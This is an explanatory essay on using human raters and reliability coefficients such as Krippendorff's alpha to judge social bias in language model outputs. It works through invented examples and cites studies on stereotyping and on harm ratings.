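# Rater disagreement as evidence of social bias in language model outputs: what reliability theory supports and where its assumption of one correct category fails

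## Judging social bias by asking people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce text that stereotypes people, demeans them or treats them unequally because of their social group. Researchers call this social bias. No instrument measures it directly from the text, so researchers usually show each output to several people, collect a label from each person, and compute how far the labels agree. Low agreement is usually considered a fault in the data. Some researchers in language technology now treat part of the disagreement as information, especially where it follows differences in gender, race, disability or another social category, though it may not be information about the output itself.

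Take an invented example. A user asks a chatbot for a very short story about a wheelchair user who starts a new job, and the model produces this:

> Maya rolled into the office with a smile that never faded. Her colleagues soon forgot their own small worries. If she could face each day so bravely, they thought, what excuse did they have?

Some readers will call this a harmless, kind story about a likeable woman. Others will notice that Maya does no work in it and is there only to cheer up people who can walk.

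In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about short stories that ChatGPT (the free 3.5 version, in February 2024) had produced about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person" in situations such as buying a car or applying for jobs. One of the nine non-binary and transgender participants was "definitely offended" by a story about a non-binary character and found it depersonalizing, while two of the eight men saw nothing problematic in such stories. The groups overlapped, since men commonly remarked that the stories focused on the character's gender identity rather than on buying the car. Because these were interviews in which each person saw only a few of the stories, they show that readers can differ like this but don't measure how often groups do.

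### From an output to a label

In a rating study, the Maya story would be an item (content analysts say "unit"), and the people who judge it would be raters. They work from a codebook, the written instructions that define the categories. Suppose the codebook asks "Does this text stereotype a person because of a social group?" and allows yes or no. Nine raters answer independently. All three disabled raters answer yes, as does one of the other six. The majority vote is five to four for no, so the story's merged label is "no" and the study counts it as free of stereotyping.

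Anyone who downloads only the merged labels can't tell this "no" from a unanimous one. The label also depends on who was on the panel. With six disabled raters and three others, answering at the same rates, the vote on the same three sentences would be about six to three for "yes". *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of how Americans evaluate political images, makes the general point that merging labels privileges whichever group dominates the pool of raters.

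*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to fill in the rest. The study then used statistical tests to find pairs of attributes that appeared together at least twice as often as the second attribute's overall frequency would predict. The resulting 1,580 pairs were the items that people rated. The study recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, who each rated 50 pairs on a five-point scale for whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each pair, and their median rating became its merged label. A median of 4 or more counted as harmful, and about 15% of the associations met that threshold.

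Using the median rating sets a strict standard for calling an association harmful. If five of eight raters find one innocent and three find it appalling, it counts as benign. Le Jeune and colleagues call this criterion deliberately conservative because they wanted associations that most raters agree are harmful.

Human labels are also increasingly used to check automated judges. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping across seven kinds of task, used a language model to label responses for three of them, and two of the study's authors labelled 150 responses by hand to check it. The model agreed with each author nearly as well as the authors agreed with each other, which the study took as a sign that the judge was not a significant source of error. That is reasonable, but two co-authors have presumably talked at length about what a stereotype is, so their agreement is weak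 evidence of how strangers would read the same responses.

### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" can refer to three different things in the Maya study, and switching between them leads to errors in arguments about disagreement.

Calling a story socially biased means claiming that it stereotypes people, demeans them or treats them unequally because of their group, and that claim includes a value judgement. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias in language technology, argues that such work should state which system behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, even when the answers seem obvious. If a codebook contains only the question "is this biased?", each rater has to decide those answers privately.

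A rater can also be biased, in the everyday sense of prejudice or leaning. An article in Judicature on what the word means in legal practice quotes a dictionary definition, "an inclination of temperament or outlook", which covers more than prejudice. A rater who answers yes when asked if a text is biased, for every text that mentions a disability, may have a low threshold rather than any prejudice, but this habit will affect the labels as surely as hostility would.

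*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes statistical bias as an effect that systematically distorts a result, whereas random error "balances out on the average". If a panel contains too few disabled people, and disabled people answer differently from other raters, the study's estimate of how many outputs are stereotyped will be off in one direction, and hiring more raters from the same pool won't fix it.

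Applying this last meaning to the Maya story requires a true value that the panel's result could distort. If the story has one correct label, the panel can get that label wrong. If it has none, the study can still misestimate the share of a stated population (adults in Britain, say, or disabled adults in Britain) who would answer yes. So a panel can be statistically biased even when no rater is prejudiced and no single label is correct.

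Schwartz and colleagues divide bias into systemic, statistical and human bias. Their categories classify the sources of harm in AI systems, including institutions, and do not match the three meanings used here.

### What a codebook can ask

Codebooks differ a lot in which kind of social bias they ask about, and the kind decides how much depends on the reader.

Unequal treatment is the kind of social bias that depends least on the reader's judgment, because researchers can test for it by sending a model two prompts that differ only in the sign of group membership and comparing the outputs. In an example from *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck et al., 2026), a company co-founder asks for an email proposing a fair split of equity among three founders. For a male co-founder, Grok-4 drafted a proposal that gave him 40% and final decision-making authority.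 For a female co-founder, it proposed 33% each and had her collaborating on key decisions. Readers can see the difference in equity without judging tone. Because outputs vary from run to run, the method samples three answers per group and judges them together.

Studies that use a model to judge bias still check its judgements against people's. Some differences between responses are appropriate, since a good answer to a medical question may well depend on the patient's sex. Staab and colleagues therefore have a judge model score both how strong the bias is and whether the difference is relevant to the question, and they checked its bias judgements against those of 47 human participants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, swapped the names of ChatGPT users and had a model rate whether the resulting pairs of responses reinforced a harmful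 stereotype, such as telling Mary she should be a nurse and John he should be a doctor. To check the model, the researchers recruited raters balanced by gender for the gender comparisons and by race for the racial ones. The model's ratings correlated strongly with the average human rating for gender (0.86) but weakly for comparisons of Hispanic with white names (0.34). The gender result held among both male and female raters, which shows that a balanced panel does not always reveal a group difference.

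Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are harder to judge because they concern what a text means. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines them precisely enough to build a codebook on. Under its definitions, a text stereotypes when it presents the members of a group as alike, as different from others, and as marked by some trait that shows who really belongs. It demeans when it disempowers a group by setting it apart, without making a trait the test of belonging. It erases when it flattens or denies differences that matter socially, for instance by declaring that bisexuality does not exist. All three are acts a text performs, unlike allocation harms, where a system's output shifts resources or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms, where it serves one group worse.

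The Maya story is hard to classify under these categories. Corvi and colleagues say that stereotyping can be flattering, citing "inspiration porn", the genre in which disabled people exist to inspire everyone else. Yet their table lists a very similar pattern, praising a group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity", under demeaning. Two raters could object to the same sentence for the same reason but choose different categories, and their answers would be counted as a disagreement.

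A matched prompt would only partly settle the question. A researcher could ask many times for the same story about a new employee who walks, and find that the unfading smile and the bravery appear only when the employee uses a wheelchair. That would be good evidence of a pattern in the model, but it would not show that the pattern demeans anyone. That judgment requires readers. We can try to determine what a person's sentence means from what the speaker intended, but Corvi and colleagues decline to attribute intentions to a language model, so for them the meaning of its output depends on uptake, which is how readers interpret it.

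Agreement figures roughly fit this picture. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), human raters scored a set of comments on ten questions, and their agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a comment was respectful and 0.78 for its sentiment, but only 0.55 for whether it dehumanized a group and 0.54 for the question about status. The ordering isn't perfect, since alpha was higher for insults (0.72) than for calls for violence (0.70), even though insults might seem more subjective.

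Tests of social bias that don't need readers are becoming less useful, so it is harder to avoid asking people. Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias with answers fixed in advance. Yet all 23 models in the *StereoTales* experiment, including Claude, produced harmful associations in open-ended writing.

### Two traditions

Content analysis, in which trained people systematically sort texts, images and broadcasts into categories, supplied both the procedure and the coefficient. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) describe its central concern as whether the data come from "irreproducible human idiosyncracies" or reflect properties of the material on which others could also agree. To test this, researchers give different people the same instructions, have them work independently,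 and check whether they produce the same data. The test requires interchangeable raters, so a good coefficient gives the same value however the raters are shuffled. Applied to the Maya study, such a coefficient registers four yeses and five noes, but not that three of the yeses came from the three disabled raters. The central concern also does not quite account for a property of the text that one group of readers reliably sees and another reliably misses.

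Perspectivism starts from that gap. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues that raters can classify the same thing differently without anyone being wrong. Weak perspectivism gathers many labels from varied raters but still reduces them to one, by a vote, a weighted vote or a discussion. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through every later stage, including model training and testing. For the Maya story, a weak perspectivist would welcome having nine raters but still record a single "no", while a strong one would record four yeses and five noes, ideally noting who gave which. The paper acknowledges that more raters cost more money and that, without a single reference label, it is unclear what a model's accuracy means. It also concedes that some of the divergent labels will come from error, inattention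 or negligence, and lists separating these from real differences of view as an unsolved problem.

Strong perspectivism sometimes includes a bolder claim. In Sirotkina's comparison of the two versions, the strong one assumes that several valid answers coexist and that correctness is relative to the group. A researcher can keep all the labels without accepting this, for example by preserving all nine answers about Maya while thinking that five of them are mistaken.

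The traditions differ in how they choose a panel. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately recruited raters from one country, Britain, because they held that groups with opposing cultural assumptions produce polarized ratings that "dilute rather than enhance the signal". Their panel was 89.9% white, and they accept that British raters may not recognize a stereotype that would be plain to people elsewhere. Basile and colleagues instead recommend raters of different origins, cultures and skills, because they expect the differences between them to be useful. Each choice is sensible given its assumption about whether such differences are noise or information.

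### What a group difference could be about

When groups of raters label the same outputs differently, the difference may be evidence about the outputs, about the raters, or about neither.

All of these explanations are possible for the Maya story. The disagreement may reflect the output. The story's last sentence does turn a woman's ordinary working day into a lesson for others, and disabled raters may be quicker to notice this because they have seen the device before. The disagreement may instead reflect the raters. Perhaps these three would say yes to nearly any story with a wheelchair in it, or the other six would say no to anything short of a slur. Or it may reflect neither. If the codebook never says whether a compliment can be a stereotype, raters will decide for themselves, and with only nine raters, chance could also affect the split. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey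 of over 110 works on rater disagreement, reports one finding that raters gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. In a five-to-four vote, the label changes if one rater in the majority answers differently on another day.

Xu and Jurgens similarly sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the annotators and the task. They add that these sources interact, which makes the question difficult. People from different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, and this disagreement depends on both the ambiguity of the output and the raters' different experiences. They also warn against inferring an individual's judgment from their group, since a fourth disabled rater might not object to Maya's smile even though three others did.

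## What Krippendorff's alpha computes

Counting how often raters match is a poor measure of agreement, because some matches would happen even if nobody read the items. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will match about half the time, and two people who answer no to nearly everything will match far more often than that. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, and its baseline is the disagreement that would arise if someone dealt out the same labels to the items at random:

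alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the raters never disagree, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as much as they would if the ratings were assigned at random, Dₒ equals Dₑ and alpha is 0. Alpha falls below 0 when they disagree more than that, as can happen when two raters read the codebook in opposite ways.

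### Ten items and two raters

Krippendorff works through a small example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, each assign 0 or 1 to ten items. Let the items be chatbot stories, and let 1 mean "yes, this stereotypes someone". The first step is to write the labels down in a data matrix, with a row for each rater and a column for each story. Grouped by how the two raters answered, the stories look like this:

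| Stories | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

They match on six stories, so their raw agreement is 60%.

The second step is to count the pairs of labels within each story. Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, because neither rater comes first. Story 1 therefore adds one 0–1 pair and one 1–0 pair, and story 2 adds two 1–1 pairs. The result is called a coincidence matrix:

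| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The totals are the numbers of 0s and 1s that Meg and Owen used between them. Eight of the 20 entries are mismatches, so Dₒ is 8/20, or 0.4.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 20, without replacement, are one 0 and one 1. That chance is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442, with 19 in the denominator because a label can't be paired with itself. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095.

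So 60% agreement is barely better than chance. The shuffled cards would match 55.8% of the time, and Meg and Owen exceed that by about four percentage points out of a possible 44. Most of their matches are shared 0s, which are likely by chance when both raters use 0 most of the time. At least one of them saw a stereotype in five of the stories, but both did in only one.

### Degrees of disagreement

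The same procedure works for any number of raters. A story with four labels produces twelve ordered pairs, each weighted by one third so that every label counts once in total. The procedure also allows missing labels, but a story with only one label is dropped because that label has no other to pair with.

What the yes-or-no example hides is the difference function, written δ², which sets how much each kind of mismatch costs. The full definitions are:

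Dₒ = (1/n) × the sum of o(c,k) × δ²(c,k)

Dₑ = (1/(n(n − 1))) × the sum of n(c) × n(k) × δ²(c,k)

Both sums run over all pairs of labels c and k. Here o(c,k) is an entry in the coincidence matrix, n(c) is the number of times the raters used label c, and n is the total number of labels that have a partner.

Another of Krippendorff's examples shows how much the choice of function matters. Four raters sort twelve items into categories numbered 1 to 5. One item has a single label and drops out, which leaves 40 labels on eleven items. The raters agree unanimously on eight items. On two others, one rater's label differs by one from the label the other three chose. On the remaining item, the four raters answer 1, 2, 3 and 4.

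| Difference function | Cost of a mismatch between c and k | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Always 1 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | Depends on how many labels lie between the two ranks | 0.815 |
| Interval | (c − k)² | 0.849 |

The ordinal function counts the labels in the ranks between c and k, adds half of those at c and half of those at k, and squares the total. For ranks 1 and 3 in this example, the total before squaring is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5. Two ranks are therefore far apart if the raters put many items between them, whatever numbers the codebook gives those ranks.

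Alpha rises down the table because these raters' disagreements are mostly small. When two labels differ, the squared distance between them averages about 2.2. If the labels were shuffled at random, the average for mismatched pairs would be about 3.7. If the raters had split between 1 and 5 every time they disagreed, interval alpha would have been lower than nominal alpha.

The effect can be much larger than it is here. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five raters judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha for the same labels was 0.76 with the ordinal function and 0.48 with the nominal one.

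A study of social bias should choose a distance function that fits its codebook. A five-point harm scale is ordered, so counting a disagreement between "mildly harmful" and "moderately harmful" as heavily as one between "not at all" and "extremely" loses information. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure have no order. But two raters who both object to the Maya story, one because it stereotypes and the other because it demeans, are surely closer to each other than to someone who finds it harmless. A researcher could set the distance between stereotyping and demeaning at 0.5, and the distance between either one and harmless at 1. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), do something similar for types of utterance in a dialogue, where it raises alpha only from about 0.80 to 0.82. They also warn that when several distances are defensible, the same labels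 yield several alphas, which makes alpha harder to interpret. Researchers should therefore choose the distances before they see the data, so that they can't try several and report the one that gives the best alpha.

### What counts as chance

Alpha has many rivals, most of which share its basic form: the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. They differ in what they take chance to be. Applied to Meg and Owen's labels, alpha and four of its rivals give these results:

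| Coefficient | What happens "by chance" | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Raters pick every category equally often | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Scott's pi | Raters draw from one pooled distribution of labels | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, but without drawing any label twice | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater draws from their own distribution | 0.56 | 0.09 |
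| Gwet's AC1 | Raters guess on some items only | 0.42 | 0.31 |

S has the obvious defect that adding unused categories to the codebook raises it. Two such categories would raise Meg and Owen's S from 0.20 to 0.47 without either of them changing an answer.

Kappa's baseline uses each rater's own rate of yes answers, so it takes as given that Owen said yes four times and Meg twice. Hayes and Krippendorff object that a systematic difference between raters is itself a failure of reliability, and that kappa does not fully penalize it. Artstein and Poesio agree that pi or alpha is the right choice when the question is whether other raters would reproduce the data. But they see a use for kappa in cases like that of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst who recommend the same share, since their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. The choice of baseline rarely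 matters in practice. In Artstein and Poesio's study with 18 raters, switching between the two kinds never changed the result beyond the third decimal place.

AC1 is a bigger departure. Gwet, in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2015), argues that pi, kappa and alpha wrongly treat all the labels as products of chance, when at most a small portion could be. AC1 estimates that portion from how evenly the raters use the categories. With two categories, the estimate is p(1 − p) divided by its maximum of 1/4, where p is the share of labels in one category. For Meg and Owen, this is 0.21/0.25, so AC1 treats 84% of the labels as guesses. Guesses would match half the time, so the expected agreement is half of 0.84, or 0.42. AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scales, with partial credit for near misses.

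The weak step is inferring that raters are guessing because they use yes and no equally often. If half the stories in a set were plainly vile and half plainly innocent, raters would use yes and no about equally often without needing to guess.

These differences matter little when the labels are well spread over the categories. Gwet computed several coefficients for Krippendorff's four-rater example and got 0.743 for alpha and 0.775 for AC1, with 82% raw agreement. The coefficients differ much more when nearly all the labels are the same.

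### Where 0.800 and 0.667 come from

Content analysts usually want an alpha of at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, restates Krippendorff's 2019 advice to aim for 1.000, usually accept 0.800 or above, reject anything under 0.667, and be stricter if someone's life may depend on the result.

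Both limits are conventions rather than mathematical results. Artstein and Poesio trace them to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, who presented the lower limit as "highly tentative and cautious". A 1996 paper by Jean Carletta brought the limits into computational linguistics, where researchers came to treat them as targets. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often follow a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch and generally accept values above 0.4. The alpha of 0.55 for dehumanization in *Rating the Raters* would therefore be too low in computational linguistics but count as moderate agreement in medical research. Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art", which seems fair.

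Alpha is also an estimate, and a single number doesn't show how precise it is. To measure how much it varies, Hayes and Krippendorff repeatedly draw pairs of judgments from the data and recompute alpha each time. For the newspaper articles, the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true alpha was below 0.800 was about 95%, and the chance that it was below 0.700 was only about 1%. They see no point in testing whether alpha is above zero, because data can easily show more agreement than chance and still be too unreliable to use.

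The confidence interval for alpha can be very wide when there are few items. For the eleven usable items in Krippendorff's four-rater example, Gwet gives an interval of 0.42 to 1 if the conclusions apply only to those four raters. If the raters are treated as a sample from a larger population, the interval widens to 0.31 to 1. Researchers studying social bias need this second kind of interval when they recruit a few people from a group and want to draw conclusions about others in that group.

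### When almost everything is harmless

Most outputs of a modern chatbot are harmless, so most labels in a bias study are likely to be the same. Alpha can then be surprisingly low even when raters agree on almost every output.

Suppose two raters read 1,000 stories and each marks 20 as stereotyping, with ten stories marked by both. The raters agree on 980 stories, but alpha is only 0.49, because the same labels assigned at random would match 96% of the time. Now suppose a much worse model wrote the stories and each rater marks 500, again with 20 mismatches. Raw agreement is still 98%, but alpha is 0.96.

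Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, alpha is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater repeats, which here is ten out of 20, or a half. They accept that the raters' labels may be overwhelmingly correct in such a case. They still think the low value is justified, because raters have to show that they can find the same rare cases, and two people who answered no to everything without reading would match just as reliably.

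*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models favour their own answers when they grade. For comparison, trained raters scored 5,364 answers from nine models on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness, with three raters per answer. All three agreed 81% of the time, but the average alpha was 0.28. Even for helpfulness and completeness, alpha reached only 0.47.

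The two averages can occur together. On a yes-or-no question, three raters would produce both if they gave the rarer answer about one time in ten. The real scales had three to seven points, so this example only illustrates the mechanism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low alpha to skewed labels, citing a critique of reliability coefficients by Zhao, Liu and Deng, *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. They also report that their raters matched a more expert team on 91% of labels on average. This is limited reassurance when labels are skewed, because a rater who always gives the most common score could match about as often. Their screening is more reassuring, since they planted spoiled answers that deserved low scores and removed raters who repeatedly missed them.

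### One set of harm ratings, two sets of alphas

Two linked studies of harmful outputs show why skew doesn't explain everything. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, gave each of four models 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Seventeen raters, who didn't know which model had written what, scored the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Alpha was 0.799 overall but 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the study with twelve raters and four newer models, and reported both AC2 and alpha for all eight models.

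| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Alpha, 2025 study | Alpha, 2026 study | AC2, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.818 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 0.794 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 0.534 | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | – | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | – | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | – | 0.360 | 0.962 |
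| GPT-5 | 73% | – | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Raters called both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 harmless 81% of the time, yet alpha is 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude. This is partly because the other 19% of ratings were spread differently. GPT-4o's reached the top of the scale, with 5% of all its ratings at "extremely harmful", whereas more than half of Claude's were "mildly harmful". If we treat the five points as numbers, GPT-4o's ratings have nearly twice the variance (1.24 against 0.66), and so nearly twice the expected disagreement. That doesn't account for the whole gap. With an interval alpha, the observed disagreement over Claude would also have to be about five times as large, which would mean that raters did find Claude's outputs harder to place on the scale.

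Ford and colleagues attribute the high AC2 and low alpha to raters of the Claude models and GPT-5 mostly disagreeing by one step. That description is accurate, but it doesn't explain the gap on its own, because an ordinal or interval alpha also discounts small steps. AC2 stays high because one step is small on a five-point scale, while alpha is low because one step is large compared with the narrow range of ratings that Claude's responses received. The raters agreed that Claude had rarely done anything very bad, but they could not reliably tell its mildly harmful responses from its harmless ones.

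Van Doren and Ford explained the low figure in the first study differently. They thought Claude refused more often, and that raters disagreed over whether a response was a full refusal or a harmless answer. More than half of the disagreements about Claude were of this kind. But in the follow-up, 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o recorded a standard refusal, against 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which makes it hard to believe that Claude refused more often in the first study.

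In the table, the alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 0.534 to 0.280 between the two studies, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.818 to 0.936. Both studies describe the same 47,408 ratings of the older models, so presumably the calculation changed. Counting refusals as a separate level below "not at all harmful" could have this effect, as could a change in the difference function. An alpha published without those details is hard to compare with any other, including one from the same team.

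The overall alpha of 0.799 makes raters look more consistent than they were on Claude or Pixtral alone. It pools a model that was often harmful with one that rarely was, and the added variation raises alpha.

### Flaw or warning?

Critics regard it as a defect that alpha can be low when agreement is high. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, argue that alpha's estimate of chance agreement mostly measures how skewed the labels are. Harder tasks should lead to more guessing, and so to more chance agreement. They report that in a controlled experiment and a simulation, alpha's estimate fell as tasks got harder, while AC1's rose. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, also favour AC2 over alpha, because AC2 was steadier in their simulations when items were unevenly spread across categories.

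This matters when comparing models. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of the biased outputs and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, independently of each other. If half of a model's outputs are biased, their alpha will be about 0.80. If only 2% are biased, it will be about 0.57, which is below the conventional limit, even though the raters are just as accurate.

Feng and Zhao also object that alpha falls as the sample grows. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha exceeds Scott's pi by (1 − pi)/2N, where N is the number of items. This difference accounts for half of Meg and Owen's alpha of 0.095. With 1,000 items it is at most about 0.001, so people evaluating language models can ignore it.

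Krippendorff answers the main charge by arguing that reliability data must vary enough to be informative. If nearly every item gets the same label, the raters have had little chance to show that they can tell the categories apart, and a low alpha properly reflects this. He also proposed a way to check whether the data are informative enough before relying on alpha. Feng and Zhao answer that the paradox persists in data that pass the check.

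The dispute is far from settled. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data, and notes that complaints about alpha and kappa have multiplied since 2013. For studies of social bias, though, Krippendorff's argument is stronger on one point. If each rater again marks 20 of the 1,000 stories as stereotyping, but never the same ones, raw agreement is 96% and AC1 is also 0.96, although the raters have not agreed on a single stereotyped story. Alpha is −0.02, which is more useful if the study's purpose is to find those stories.

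The critics are still right that a low alpha can come from a shortage of biased outputs as well as from poor rating, and a reader can't tell which from the coefficient alone. Krippendorff's own remedy is a better sample. By the rule that Artstein and Poesio report, each category should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each apply a label to 2% of outputs, meeting that rule would take 12,500 outputs. Hardly any team will pay to have that many rated, so the practical alternative is to deliberately include more outputs suspected of bias. Alpha then describes that selection, not what the model normally writes.

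## Why content analysis demands agreement

Critics and defenders of alpha argue about how to measure agreement, but few doubt that a study needs it. Suppose a company's staff read its chatbot's stories and report that 2% stereotype disabled people, while a disability charity's staff put the figure at 20%. An outsider can't tell how much of the gap comes from the stories and how much from the staff, so neither figure is much use. If strangers could use the company's codebook and arrive at the same labels, the charity would at least know what the company had counted, and could argue about whether the codebook left something out.

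### Stability, replicability and accuracy

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three measures of reliability by the faults they can detect:

| Measure | What the researcher compares | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A rater's labels with the same rater's later labels for the same items | Inconsistency over time |
| Replicability | The labels of different raters who work independently from the same codebook | Inconsistency over time and disagreement between raters |
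| Accuracy | The labels with a trusted standard | Both of these, and any leaning towards particular categories or results |

A rater who answers yes to every story with a wheelchair in it is perfectly stable, because the rater would give the same answers if asked again. Comparing these answers with other raters' answers will expose the habit unless the other raters share it. In that case, only a comparison with a trusted standard could expose it.

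Accuracy is the strongest of these properties, but Krippendorff recommends measuring replicability. Measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which is rarely available, and a study that had one for every item would not need raters. For the Maya story, the standard would have to be an authoritative answer to whether it stereotypes disabled people. A panel of disability scholars could supply one, but they would also be raters, and someone would have to check whether they agreed.

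Krippendorff allows testing a small part of the data against a standard. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did something like this when they planted spoiled answers to catch careless raters. This would be harder for social bias, because the easiest stories to plant are blatant ones, and a rater who catches every slur may still see nothing wrong with Maya's smile.

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, sets out the usual reasoning that agreement shows the rating process is reliable, and that a reliable process is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. It is necessary because, if every item has one correct label, one of two raters must be wrong whenever they give different answers to a yes-or-no question. Meg and Owen disagreed about four of their ten stories, so at least four of their 20 labels were wrong, whichever answers were correct. This is only a minimum, because they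 could also have been wrong together about the other six stories.

### The argument and its premises

Krippendorff's case for relying on replicability comes down to this:

1. The raters work independently, and all they share is the codebook.
2. If their labels match much more often than chance would allow, the codebook and the texts must have produced the match.
3. Other people who have the codebook can therefore interpret the labels, criticize them and build on them.

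The argument is good partly because it doesn't require raters to be experts or free of prejudice. Two strangers will not usually share the same odd opinions, so when their labels agree, the agreement is more likely to come from the material.

But raters always share more than a codebook, including a language, often a country and sometimes an office. Krippendorff warns that agreement will be deceptively high if researchers recruit close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, train raters thoroughly without recording how, or let them settle doubtful cases by discussion. Artstein and Poesio found several such practices in computational linguistics. Teams added rules to the codebook during rating, and they used long-term collaborators as raters, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research. The same doubt applies to the two co-authors who checked the automated judge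 in *Redirected, Not Removed*.

Nobody can remove what the raters share, so Krippendorff asks researchers to describe it. He wants them to be able to explain how they chose and trained their raters, so that others can repeat the process. Artstein likewise wants raters to come from a well-defined population, so that researchers know what assumptions the raters bring. This weakens the first premise to one that a study can satisfy, namely that the raters share the codebook and a background the researchers have reported.

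Under the weaker premise, raters may agree because they share a background rather than because they followed the codebook. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If nine people who have never thought much about disability all answer no to the Maya story, their agreement is perfect, but we can't tell from it whether they followed the codebook or their common habits. Agreement is better evidence when the raters have little else in common, as with the optimistic and pessimistic stock analysts. If a disability activist and a retired soldier apply the codebook the same way to story after story, their backgrounds are unlikely to explain the agreement.

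Even when the texts do produce the agreement, raters may be responding to something other than what the codebook describes. Artstein gives an invented example in which two raters classify 100 questions and 100 statements as requests for information, offers or assertions. Their alpha is 0.698 for all 200 items, but only 0.058 for the questions alone and 0.187 for the statements alone. The raters can tell questions from statements, which hardly requires a codebook, but there is little evidence that they can recognize offers.

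As in Van Doren and Ford's harm ratings, pooling hid a weakness in a real study that Artstein worked on. Four raters scored how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.097 for replies that evaded it. The low figure hardly affected the overall one because the raters agreed that evasive replies were generally incoherent, though not on which were worse. Artstein advises computing agreement separately for each kind of material.

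The last premise is that others can use the labels. Krippendorff argues that if replicability were perfect, analysts could use the codebook in reverse to recover what each label stands for. Someone who found "stereotyping: yes" in a spreadsheet, for example, would know roughly what sort of story received that label. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding transcripts and other verbal data, defends agreement on similar grounds. It treats analysis as persuasion, and agreement as the main way researchers check that they have defined their categories clearly enough for readers to follow.

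The chapter also explains why raters struggle to agree on some categories. They can agree only as far as they understand the setting the words came from. Almost anyone can tell when a student in an interview has named an author, but very few people can work out what "this" and "here" refer to in a recording of a man talking while he looks at his computer screen. Inspirational stories about disabled people may fall somewhere in between, since readers who have seen dozens of these stories will recognize the pattern sooner.

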